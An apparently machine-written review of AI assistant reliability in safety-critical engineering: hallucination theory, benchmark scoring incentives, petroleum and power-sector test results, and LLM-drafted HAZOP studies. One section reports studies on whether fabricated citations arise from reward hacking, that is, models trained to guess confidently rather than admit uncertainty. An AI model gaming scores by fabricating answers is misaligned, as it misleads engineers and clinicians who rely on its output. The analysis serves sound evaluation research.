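# Reliability of AI Assistants in Safety-Critical Engineering and Medicine: Errors, Expert Review and the Checking of Accuracy Claims

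## What does it mean for an AI assistant to be reliable in safety-critical work?

An AI assistant is a language model, with or without search and other tools, that answers questions or drafts documents for a professional. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Engineers and clinicians use AI assistants in safety-critical work, where a wrong answer can injure or kill someone.

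AI assistants have uses throughout the life of an engineered system. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) lists deriving requirements from regulations, checking requirements for contradictions, writing test cases and updating manuals. A drilling engineer planning a well might ask how dense the drilling fluid must be to hold back the pressure in the rock. A process engineer at a chemical plant might ask for the first draft of a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a structured team review of how each part of a plant could deviate from its design and what would follow. A doctor might ask for an antibiotic dose for a patient with failing kidneys, or for a one-page summary of a long medical record.

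Some assistants answer only from what the model learned in training. Others use retrieval, in which software fetches documents, such as a plant's own procedures, and gives them to the model to answer from. A test result is hard to interpret unless the testers state which kind they tested.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Without searching the web, each model gave a different wrong title and year. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2025 three newer models, GPT-5, Claude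 Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek, each gave a different wrong expansion of the initials "PGGB", again without searching. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model until it assigns high probability to the text in its training corpus. The model learns spelling, grammar and the usual form of a technical answer because they recur in millions of documents. A detail that occurs in only one document offers no recurring pattern for the model to learn. When a question calls for such a detail, the model still produces an answer in the right form, such as a date, a part number or a dose in milligrams, whether or not the content is correct.

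Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing two tasks: generating a statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task. One counts a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but erroneous statements. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

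Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err<sub>iiv</sub> ("is it valid") is the share of statements the model misclassifies in an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures a mismatch in the model's probabilities that pretraining tends to make small. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. For people whose birthdays never appeared in training, the model's classifications are close to random, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is near one half and nearly every date the model generates will be wrong. A companion result gives a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. This holds even if the training text contains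 no errors.

Country capitals appear often in training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Much of what professionals need is rarer, like the birthday. The relief-valve setting for one vessel appears in one document, or in none that the model was trained on. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the theory. People mention published papers many times, so the rule of thumb predicts few invented references, but models have invented many. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the rule of thumb.

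### Why later training has not removed the problem

After pretraining, developers tune the model to be useful and compare versions on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. The usual rule gives one point for matching the reference answer (the answer the test treats as correct) and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining, and a developer who selects for high scores selects for guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

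Accuracy alone does not show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports results for two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, using default settings and apparently no search. The first, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left the rest unanswered. The second, GPT-5-mini, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the remaining 63.2%. Although o4-mini was more accurate, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions if each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, while GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

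Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If an error loses L points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1+L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Even a penalty of 9 is mild for a dose calculation. In February 2026 they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with such penalties stated. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to everything. These were leading models at the time, though not by December 2026.

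It is less certain how much incentives are to blame. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested this on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of 8 to 72 billion parameters, answering from memory. The rate of fabricated citations, references to works that do not exist, rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking the post-trained models for sources raised the rate further. But the results did not support Naboulsi's preregistered prediction that the rise would be steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. Instruction-following could produce the same results, since a model asked for references may supply some because the user requested them. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*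 (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which rewarding several models for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in the larger models. The tests included mathematics problems, which are very different from citations.

The sharper disagreement is over what is lost when a model abstains. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reply in effect that a model can't abstain on the right questions unless its confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, which it does poorly.

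Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A system that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to distrust. For that they need discrimination, which researchers often measure as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is useless, 1.0 is perfect). Yona and colleagues find published values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with a value of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85, it meant discarding about 28%.

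The SimpleQA figures fit this rather well. When GPT-5-mini was instructed to guess, its share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its share of wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the answers it had withheld were right, so it had abstained well, but it had still missed about a quarter of the questions it got right when guessing.

There is some evidence that models also make incomplete use of their internal signals. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters, no search) on questions that had no answer or lacked the necessary text. Internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average value of 0.81 on the same scale, yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small add-on trained on that activity improved the decision to answer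 or abstain by 12.2 percentage points. This doesn't refute Yona and colleagues, because spotting an unanswerable question is a different task from spotting one's own wrong answer. It suggests that the problem can be reduced but not eliminated.

### Kinds of error

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The output states something false | A pump "has a low-flow trip" that nobody fitted |
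| Invented source (fabricated citation) | The output cites a work that does not exist | A journal article on kidney dosing that nobody wrote |
| Misreported source (unsupported citation) | The output cites a real work for something it does not say | A real guideline, cited for a dose it never mentions |
| Wrong number | A calculation, unit or copied value is wrong | A fluid density worked out from the wrong depth |
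| Omission | The output leaves out something that matters | A HAZOP draft with no row for a valve left shut |
| Outdated rule | The output gives a rule that used to be right | An exposure limit from a superseded edition |
| Misplaced confidence | The wording is more certain, or less, than the evidence allows | "The safe dose is…" where trials disagree |

A dangerous error in drilling fluid density can look ordinary. The fluid's pressure at the bottom of a well, in pounds per square inch (psi), is 0.052 times its density in pounds per gallon times the vertical depth in feet. Suppose a slanted well is 12,000 feet long but only 10,000 feet deep, and the rock pressure is 6,240 psi. The fluid must weigh at least 12.0 pounds per gallon. Using the length instead of the depth gives 10.0, which is a normal density for drilling fluid but leaves the pressure 1,040 psi too low, so oil or gas can flow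 into the well.

Other researchers classify errors differently. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* has separate categories for including irrelevant material and for bad reasoning from accurate information. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish output that contradicts its source from output that adds something the source does not contain. The addition may be true, but it can still mislead a clinician. If a record does not mention allergies and the summary reads "no known allergies", the summary may be correct, but perhaps nobody asked the patient. These differences in classification matter when comparing hallucination rates. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results because definitions,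 models and settings varied so much, and only five of the sources were empirical studies.

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Reliability also depends on where the errors occur, how much harm each could do and whether anyone would notice. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions, and an engineer reviews every answer.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
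|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong answers that could injure someone | 5 | 30 |
| Dangerous errors the reviewer catches | 4 | 10 |
| Dangerous errors that get through | 1 | 20 |

Assistants A and B are both 95% accurate, ignoring sampling uncertainty. A's mistakes are mostly minor, such as a misnamed form, and its few dangerous ones look odd enough for a reader to notice. B's mistakes are wrong densities and doses that look plausible, so B gets twenty times as many dangerous errors past the reader.

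A false acceptance occurs when a reviewer or an automated check passes a wrong output. A false rejection occurs when a correct output is refused, which wastes time and, in a clinic, can delay the right treatment. The residual error rate is the share of outputs still wrong after all checks and reviews. This rate can mislead unless errors are counted separately by severity. If the reviewer passes every harmless mistake, for example, assistant A's residual error rate is 4.6% and assistant B's is 4.0%, so B looks more reliable regardless of how serious the remaining errors are.

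An average can also hide clusters of errors. Suppose all 30 of B's dangerous errors, and none of its other errors, are in answers to 100 questions about slanted wells. B is then right 70% of the time for engineers who plan those wells, but their colleagues recommend it because it is right 98% of the time for them.

### Sorting uses by autonomy and impact

How much harm an error does also depends on what happens to the output next. Otten and colleagues grade each use on two scales. Autonomy has four levels:

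- **Assisted (0):** the model improves what the user wrote.
- **Guided (1):** it proposes, and a person approves each step.
- **Supervised (2):** it does a task alone while a person monitors.
- **Fully automated (3):** people use the output without looking at it first.

Impact is low, medium or high, depending on how badly a wrong output could affect safety, reliability or compliance. Impact and autonomy together determine one of four risk classes, from minimal to high, and each higher class requires more validation. The scheme draws on established safety standards such as IEC 61508, using impact in place of severity and autonomy in place of controllability, the chance that a person can still intervene. The same model can therefore be a minimal risk when used to edit a memo and a high risk when its output changes a control setting.

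Otten and colleagues rate a tool that checks requirements and suggests rewording as low risk, because it is at level 1 with medium impact. They rate a tool that tells non-lawyers whether a law applies to them as high risk. It is at level 3 with high impact, and its users cannot tell when it is wrong.

The first verdict seems too generous. It rests on the engineer approving every change, so that "potential deviations are detected immediately". This assumes that the engineer never approves a wrong change. One reason to doubt that is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Otten and colleagues also concede that the framework cannot yet measure how mature an application is. An organisation can use it to decide how much checking a use deserves, but someone still has to find out how often the assistant errs and how often the checking catches those errors.

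*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper on language models in the engineering of safety-critical systems, warns against unwarranted rejection of these tools as well as over-reliance. It adds a third scale, the observability of the output, which helps distinguish cases that the other two treat alike. For example, an engineer can recompute a fluid density in a minute, but to notice that a HAZOP draft lacks a row, the team has to think of the missing hazard on its own.

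## How well do assistants answer oil, gas and power engineering questions?

Most of the public evidence on how often assistants err in oil, gas and power engineering comes from benchmarks of exam-style questions. Two petroleum benchmarks published in 2026 give very different results. On FormationEval, the best models answer more than 97% of the questions correctly. On PetroBench, no model scores above 65.3% on multiple choice or 74.3% on true/false, where guessing gives 50%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.8% on FormationEval and 62.3% on PetroBench's multiple-choice questions, so an engineer's estimate of how much checking its answers need would depend on which score they had seen.

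### How the two petroleum tests differ

*FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (Ermilov, 2026) describes 505 four-option questions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Ermilov gave the model the chapters of two textbooks, plus some open course material, and told it to write 5 to 12 questions per chapter that tested concepts and could be answered without having seen the chapter. Ermilov, a petrophysicist (a specialist in the physical properties of rock), reviewed the whole set in batches and checked two to five questions per chapter closely against the source. No second expert reviewed the set. In December 2025, Ermilov tested 72 models on the questions, showing them only each question and its four options.

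Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *PetroBench* from existing questions in university finals, textbook exercises, online documents and industry qualification exams. It has 1,200 items, with 300 each of multiple choice, true/false, term definition and short answer. The items are split evenly between drilling, production (getting the oil to the surface) and reservoir engineering (how fluids move through the rock). The team used a scoring rule to remove incomplete, off-topic or repetitive items, then ran several models on the multiple-choice and true/false items. When the models consistently got an item wrong, specialists checked it for ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer. The team tested eight models on the final set, without search or other tools.

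| Developer | FormationEval | PetroBench, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 99.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 62.3% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2: 94.9% | V3.2 Thinking: 44.7% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking: 97.2% | Kimi K2.5: 65.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 97.0% | Claude Opus 4.6: 54.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 97.4% | GPT-5.4: 41.7% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: 97.6% | Grok 4.2: 28.0% |

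The PetroBench figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is doubtful because the model's scores in the three subjects add up to 141 out of 300, or 47%, but the reported total is 125. By December 2026, the developers of all these models had released newer ones.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The choice of models does not explain the gap. Both tests included Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and in the other four rows the newer version scored lower.

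Differences in subject matter also explain little of the gap in scores. More than half of FormationEval is petrophysics, which PetroBench does not treat as a separate subject, and only 24 FormationEval questions concern drilling. But the gap remains where the subjects overlap. Gemini 3 Pro answered every reservoir and drilling question in FormationEval correctly. In PetroBench it got 66 out of 100 multiple-choice questions right in reservoir engineering and 56 in drilling.

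Benchmark builders sometimes discard questions that every model answers correctly, which lowers all the scores. Neither paper describes doing this. All 72 models tested on FormationEval, including one with only 3 billion parameters, answered the same 21.6% of the questions correctly, and those questions count towards the scores. PetroBench used models to screen for questions that models got wrong, so removing any of those would have tended to raise the scores. PetroBench's multiple-choice questions are also not supposed to be especially hard. Only two of the 300 are labelled "advanced", compared with 99 of FormationEval's 505 labelled "hard", though a model assigned the labels in both cases.

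FormationEval has a flaw that helps guessers. In the first version, the correct answer was the longest of the four in over 55% of questions, compared with 25% by chance. Ermilov lengthened 136 wrong options, which reduced this to 43.2%. The length cue is strongest in the questions labelled hard, where the longest option is right 55.6% of the time. Certain words also helped guessers rule out wrong options. "Always", for example, appeared 49 times, only in wrong options. Ermilov replaced it with synonyms such as "invariably", but these now also appear only in wrong options.

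It is possible to estimate how much this matters. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate *g*, its score is

$$s = k + (1-k)\,g \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

If PetroBench's questions also have four options, *g* is 25%, and Gemini 3 Pro's score of 62.3% means that it could answer about 50% of them without guessing. A model that could answer 50% of FormationEval's questions and picked the longest option for the rest would score about 71%. So the length bias might add nine points to a middling model's score, but it can't raise that score from 62% to 99.8%.

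Ermilov checked whether models exploit the length cue and found that they choose the longest option 38–47% of the time. This doesn't show whether they use the cue, because a model that got every answer right on merit would choose the longest option 43.2% of the time. Ermilov also argues that the bias should not distort comparisons between models, since all of them face the same questions, and treats the scores as a way to rank models rather than a measure of competence. The caution about competence seems right, but models may differ in how much they use the cue, which could distort the rankings.

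The most likely remaining explanation is that the tests call for different kinds of knowledge. FormationEval's instructions steered GPT-5.2 towards concepts explained in standard textbooks, and Ermilov checked that the wrong options were "plausible but clearly wrong". PetroBench's drilling questions involve tool parameters, operating codes and the provisions of industry standards. Wang and colleagues read through wrong answers and found that models could explain a principle but failed to identify an exact parameter or tell two similar concepts apart. They suggest that such details are too rare in general training text. Their suggestion fits the theory that models err most on facts that seldom appear in training, but it is still conjecture because nobody counted how often these facts appear.

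The language of the questions may also affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues don't state which language they used, though their cleaning step included tidying "mixed Chinese-English text". The four Chinese models averaged 50.3% on multiple choice and the four others 46.7%, and the paper suggests the Chinese models may have benefited from wider coverage of Chinese petroleum textbooks. But Grok 4.2 accounts for the whole difference, since the other three non-Chinese models average 52.9%. The comparison is therefore poor evidence for a language effect, though it doesn't rule out that questions about Chinese standards are hard for every model.

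Grok 4.2 got only 11 of 100 drilling questions right, which is low enough to raise doubts about the scoring. Blind guessing among four options would do that badly only about once in 2,500 attempts. Wang and colleagues blame "over-reasoning", in which extra reasoning leads the model away from the obvious answer. But Grok averaged 4.4 seconds per multiple-choice question, the second-fastest time of the eight models, while the two most accurate models took 35 and 41 seconds. A fault in how the software read Grok's answers, or errors in the reference answers, would explain the score at least as well.

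Models score higher on true/false questions than on multiple-choice ones, but most of the difference disappears after the same correction for guessing. Wang and colleagues read the higher scores as a sign that models do not simply benefit from better odds. After the correction, Gemini 3 Pro could answer about 50% of the multiple-choice questions and 49% of the true/false ones without guessing, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 40% and 41%. The two figures are within seven points for six of the eight models, but for Grok they are 4% and 27%.

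Neither paper reports how working engineers score. If experienced drillers also got about 65% on PetroBench, the questions would look obscure or the answer key unreliable. If they got 95%, the models would have a serious gap that FormationEval doesn't detect. Giving both tests to a small group of engineers would do more to show which is true than testing another eight models. Until someone does this, FormationEval is decent evidence that models can handle textbook geoscience, and neither score should be read as an error rate for work on a well.

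### What happens when the options are taken away

Engineers at work rarely have four answers to choose from. EPRI, a non-profit energy research institute in the United States, tested how much this matters by giving AI models both multiple-choice and open questions about the power industry. According to EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025), 94 experts wrote and reviewed the more than 2,100 questions, which cover 35 areas of the industry and draw on public sources such as EPRI's own reports. The models first answered multiple-choice questions from memory, then again with web search, and finally wrote short answers to open questions.

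EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a set of slides from November 2025, gives scores for four models:

| Model | Multiple choice, no search | Multiple choice, with search | Open answer, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 | 88 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 88 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 88 | 63 |
| Grok 4 | 88 | 88 | 52 |

These percentages are weighted by difficulty, with a hard question counting three times as much as an easy one. Removing the answer options lowered scores by 21 to 36 points. All four models had scored 88 on multiple choice with search, but their scores differed without the options.

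Lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. If the questions had four options, a model able to answer 64% of them unaided would reach 73% by guessing the rest blindly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88%. Some of the remaining gap probably arises because the options help a model catch its mistakes. In the slanted-well example from the previous section, using the wrong depth gives a fluid density of 10.0 instead of 12.0. If the options are 11.6, 12.0, 12.4 and 13.1, anyone who gets 10.0 knows it is wrong and tries again, but questions at work come without options that would reveal the mistake.

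The choice of questions and the marking could also contribute to the drop in scores. EPRI's press release (EPRI, 2025) gives the average drop as 27 points and describes the open questions as the same questions in a different form, but EPRI (2026) specifies that only a subset was reworded. If that subset was harder than the full set, some of the drop is not due to the format. Marking differs too, because software can mark a multiple-choice answer by matching a letter, while marking a written answer requires judging whether it is right. EPRI automated this step, with expert review as an option.

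EPRI reports that the top models scored 46–71% on the hardest open-ended questions, which were meant for specialists. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025), a news report on the same study, puts GPT-5 at 63% and the other models between 46% and 59%. The top scores differ, but in both accounts the best models got a large share of the specialist questions wrong.

Web search helped only slightly. The gain was 2–4% according to the press release, and 0, 1, 1 and 4 points on multiple choice according to the slides. EPRI warns that search can also bring in irrelevant or misleading pages. Retrieval could still be useful if it drew on a utility's own relay settings and switching procedures, which a public web search cannot find.

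EPRI ran each model three times to see how much its score varied, and reported the median with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true scores compatible with the measured one. It drew these intervals as bars in its slides and noted that the open questions "increased variability", but gave no figure for the spread. Even a narrow spread would be only mildly reassuring, because two runs can both score 64% while getting different questions right, so an engineer who asks the same question twice may get different answers. A model that repeats the same mistakes in every run would also have a narrow spread.

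All the models in the table were at least a year old by December 2026. EPRI has since turned the study into a live benchmark and adds new models as it tests them. The summary on EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* still lists the difficulty of open answers among its main findings, so the gap seems to persist in newer models, though it may well be smaller now.

PetroBench's short-answer scores combine accuracy with other qualities, so 7.5 out of 10 does not mean that 75% of the answers were right. Its eight models averaged between 7.1 and 8.2 on short answers, far above their multiple-choice percentages. Wang and colleagues conclude that models do better on open questions, which seems to be the opposite of EPRI's result. But two language models graded the short answers, giving accuracy 40% of the weight, conciseness 25%, and coherence and relevance 15% each. (These add up to only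 95%.) An answer that earned 5 out of 10 for accuracy, which the marking guide describes as "noticeable inaccuracies", and full marks for everything else would score 7.5, close to the average for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5.

The same judges gave the human reference answers only 6.5 for short answers and 6.8 for definitions. Wang and colleagues explain that the judges also graded the models' written reasoning, which the reference answers lacked. But if the reference answers scored lower than nearly every model, the scale measures something other than correctness. An answer that breaks a physical law or has a critical unit error can score no more than 2, but this cap would not apply to a density that is wrong but physically possible.

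EPRI's figures are therefore the better guide to how far to trust a written answer, even though they come from older models. EPRI Journal advises utilities to start with uses where errors are easy to detect and have limited impact, and to keep engineers in charge of work that affects safety or compliance.

### Oil companies' own tests and specialised models

Companies that consider buying or training a model often build their own tests. ADNOC, the national oil company of Abu Dhabi, did so as part of a project called EnergyAI. Castanedo, Bhattacharya and colleagues presented the results in *Assessing the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Oil and Gas Industry* at ADIPEC, a petroleum conference, in November 2025. They used multiple-choice questions covering the industry from wells to refineries, and open questions marked for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B,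 which a company can run on its own computers, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Smaller Llama models did well for their size. But all the models had "notable limitations" in knowledge and reasoning about oil and gas.

The abstract gives no scores and doesn't specify whether the models could search, so the result can't be compared numerically with the others. The result is still a rough check on FormationEval, where GPT-4o scored 92.9%. A model can apparently score that high on textbook geoscience and still disappoint people who test it on a wider range of the industry's work.

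Castanedo and colleagues take these shortcomings as a reason to adapt models to the industry. They may be right, but GPT-4o was already an old model when they presented their paper. In Ermilov's test a month later, Gemini 3 Pro made one error and GPT-4o made 36, although Gemini's developer has not advertised any special petroleum training for it. A specialised model that beats GPT-4o could easily do worse than a newer general one, so a buyer should ask for a comparison with the best general model available at the time, given access to the same documents. Otherwise the buyer can't tell whether an advantage comes from the special training or from the documents.

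EPRI could run such a comparison. It is developing a language model trained on power-sector data and an assistant that retrieves from EPRI's research library, and it plans to test both alongside general models. It also plans to measure accuracy, trust and operational effects in pilots where utilities use assistants in their daily work.

### What the tests leave out

Few questions in the petroleum tests require calculation. Only 19 of PetroBench's 300 short-answer questions do, and fewer than one in ten of FormationEval's medium and hard questions. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (Chen, Huang and Sun, 2026) had three models work out how power flows through a network with three connection points, using a textbook method that starts from a guess and corrects it step by step. Ordinary software solves such a problem almost instantly. Given a plain description of the problem,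 the best of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within 5% of the right answer in 54% of the 50 cases. With a more structured prompt, its average error tripled. A high score on a knowledge test would not have revealed this weakness. The models were old by the time of the study in May 2026, however, and an assistant that can run code should do much better.

The published scores give equal weight to a wrong answer about the age of a rock and a wrong answer about when to close a blowout preventer, the set of valves that seals a well in an emergency. A multiple-choice test also gives no credit for asking for a missing measurement, which is sometimes the only safe response.

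A crew on a live well has to work out which facts are missing and what to do until it has them. Suppose the volume of drilling fluid in the surface tanks rises by a few barrels. Oil or gas may be entering the well and pushing the fluid out, in which case the crew must shut the well in quickly. Or cracks in the rock may be returning fluid they took in earlier, and making the fluid heavier could then open the cracks further. Or somebody may have moved fluid between tanks without telling the driller. A sensor may also be faulty, and the crew may have only minutes to decide. PetroBench has many questions about shutting in wells and controlling pressure, but each is fully stated and has one reference answer. None of these benchmarks measures whether an assistant would help or mislead a crew that is missing some of the facts.

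## Can assistants find the hazards in a chemical plant or a machine?

In a hazard study, engineers start from a design and have to work out what could go wrong with it, whereas an exam question states the problem. Language models can write such a study in minutes and in the right format, but the content is much less dependable. In the most direct test on a chemical plant, which used models that were already old, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they produced were valid. Newer models do better in some ways, but they were poor at rating how dangerous a hazard is in a September 2026 test on cars.

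### How a HAZOP works

Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s, according to *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), a literature review. The chemical industry adopted the method widely after the Flixborough disaster killed 28 people, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's guide to it. A HAZOP aims to prevent accidents such as the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people after a tower was overfilled during start-up.

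The team starts from a piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), a drawing that shows the plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments and how they connect. It then works through these steps:

1. Divide the diagram into sections, called nodes, such as one vessel and its outlet pipe.
2. Combine a guide word ("no", "more", "less", "reverse") with a quantity such as flow, pressure or level. This gives a deviation, such as "less level".
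3. List the realistic causes of the deviation.
4. Work out the consequences of each cause.
5. List the safeguards already in the design, and recommend more if they are not enough.

Suppose a high-pressure vessel separates gas from liquid, and a valve at the bottom lets the liquid run into a storage tank built for low pressure. One cause of the deviation "less level" is the valve sticking open. All the liquid then drains out, the gas follows it into the tank, and the tank can burst. A relief valve on the tank, which opens when the pressure gets too high, is a safeguard. The team records each such chain, called a scenario, as a row in a worksheet.

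Repeating this for every deviation in every node takes a group of specialists a long time, so companies want to automate it. *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) reviewed 18 commercial products and found that only two used AI. One of these was based on a language model, and its users complained of hallucinations and inaccuracy. The tool's maker also found hallucinations. Jamieson's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* reports that better prompts improved the results dramatically over a week of development but never eliminated minor hallucinations, such as failures that could not realistically happen. Users also had to type in each piece of equipment, because no software could then read P&IDs reliably.

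### Similar wording, wrong physics

Later models accept images, so researchers could give them the diagram itself. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same P&ID and the same standard prompt, apparently without search or other tools. Each model wrote worksheets dozens of pages long, which the team compared with a worksheet that experts had prepared.

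All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet. Yet the share of scenarios that made sense as scenarios was only 0.19 to 0.37. The similarity score is an F1, which combines precision *P* (how much of the model's text matches the reference) with recall *R* (how much of the reference the model's text reproduces):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An invented row for the separator shows how both results can hold.

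| Column | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Low level in the separator | Low level in the separator |
| Cause | The level valve sticks open | The level valve sticks open |
| Consequence | Liquid drains out, high-pressure gas enters the storage tank, and the tank bursts | Liquid drains out, high-pressure gas enters the storage tank, and the separator bursts |
| Safeguard | Relief valve on the tank | Relief valve on the separator |

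Each version has 28 words, and 26 of them match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 93%. But the model's consequence is physically wrong. Gas leaving the separator lowers the pressure there and raises it in the tank, so the tank is in danger. The model also puts the safeguard on the wrong vessel, so a plant designed from this row could leave the tank unprotected. If seven rows in a ten-row worksheet had an error like this and the other three were perfect, the average similarity would be 95%, but only 30% of the scenarios would be valid. Software that matches words by meaning instead of spelling would not help much, because "tank" and "separator" are closely related terms.

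The similarity score therefore shows mainly that the models had learned the style of a HAZOP worksheet. Even a better way of matching text would be a weak test, because experts' own analyses differ. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, argues that five experienced engineers analysing the same system will draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident).

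Low validity also makes a draft expensive to use. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. If its validity was within the reported range, 7 to 13 of those were usable, and a reviewer had to find and remove the other 22 to 28. The cheapest model, Llama, cost $0.011 per worksheet, so nearly all the cost of such a draft is the experts' time.

The assistants suggested mostly procedural safeguards. For the separator, one might be an instruction to check the level every hour. The tank could burst between checks, whereas a relief valve opens even if nobody has noticed the problem. Gemini suggested the most safeguards, 1.79 per deviation, but extra instructions do not make up for a missing relief valve.

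Lee and colleagues used a single diagram, and results might differ for another plant. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, almost two years before the paper came out in February 2026, so the validity figures probably understate what the models of December 2026 can do. The figures also do not measure how many of the plant's real hazards the models left out of their worksheets, which is at least as important for safety.

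### HAZOP drafts from newer systems

One way to improve a draft is to break up the task. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) tried this on a portable system for producing water in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They split the analysis across several prompts, gave the model worked examples and told it to reason in steps. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The abstract doesn't identify the model or give scores, so the study is more useful as a design to copy than as evidence of accuracy. Rating coverage separately is a good idea because a worksheet can be accurate in every row and still omit an important hazard.

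Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report generating about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. At three minutes a row, an expert would need ten hours to review them. Liang and Sin compare models and ways of dividing up the work, but they rely on experts' qualitative judgement because few industrial HAZOPs are available to test against. This shortage may be the main reason nobody seems to have published a validity figure like Lee's for current models.

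*ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) describes the most ambitious recent example, an ammonia plant designed in late October 2026 by agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 with access to simulation and calculation tools. The agents' hazard and operability study (HAZOP) has 16 nodes and 72 scenarios and cost about $12 in model usage fees.

One of its rows concerns a furnace that heats gas inside metal tubes. If the temperature controller reads too low, it increases the fuel supply, and the tubes can overheat and rupture. The draft lists the controller's own high-temperature alarm but does not count it as a safeguard, because the alarm belongs to the control loop that caused the problem. The draft recommends an independent automatic shutdown. This is sound engineering, with the kind of cause-and-effect reasoning that most scenarios in Lee's test seem to have lacked. But it is a single row, picked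 as an illustration, and no HAZOP team has reviewed the study.

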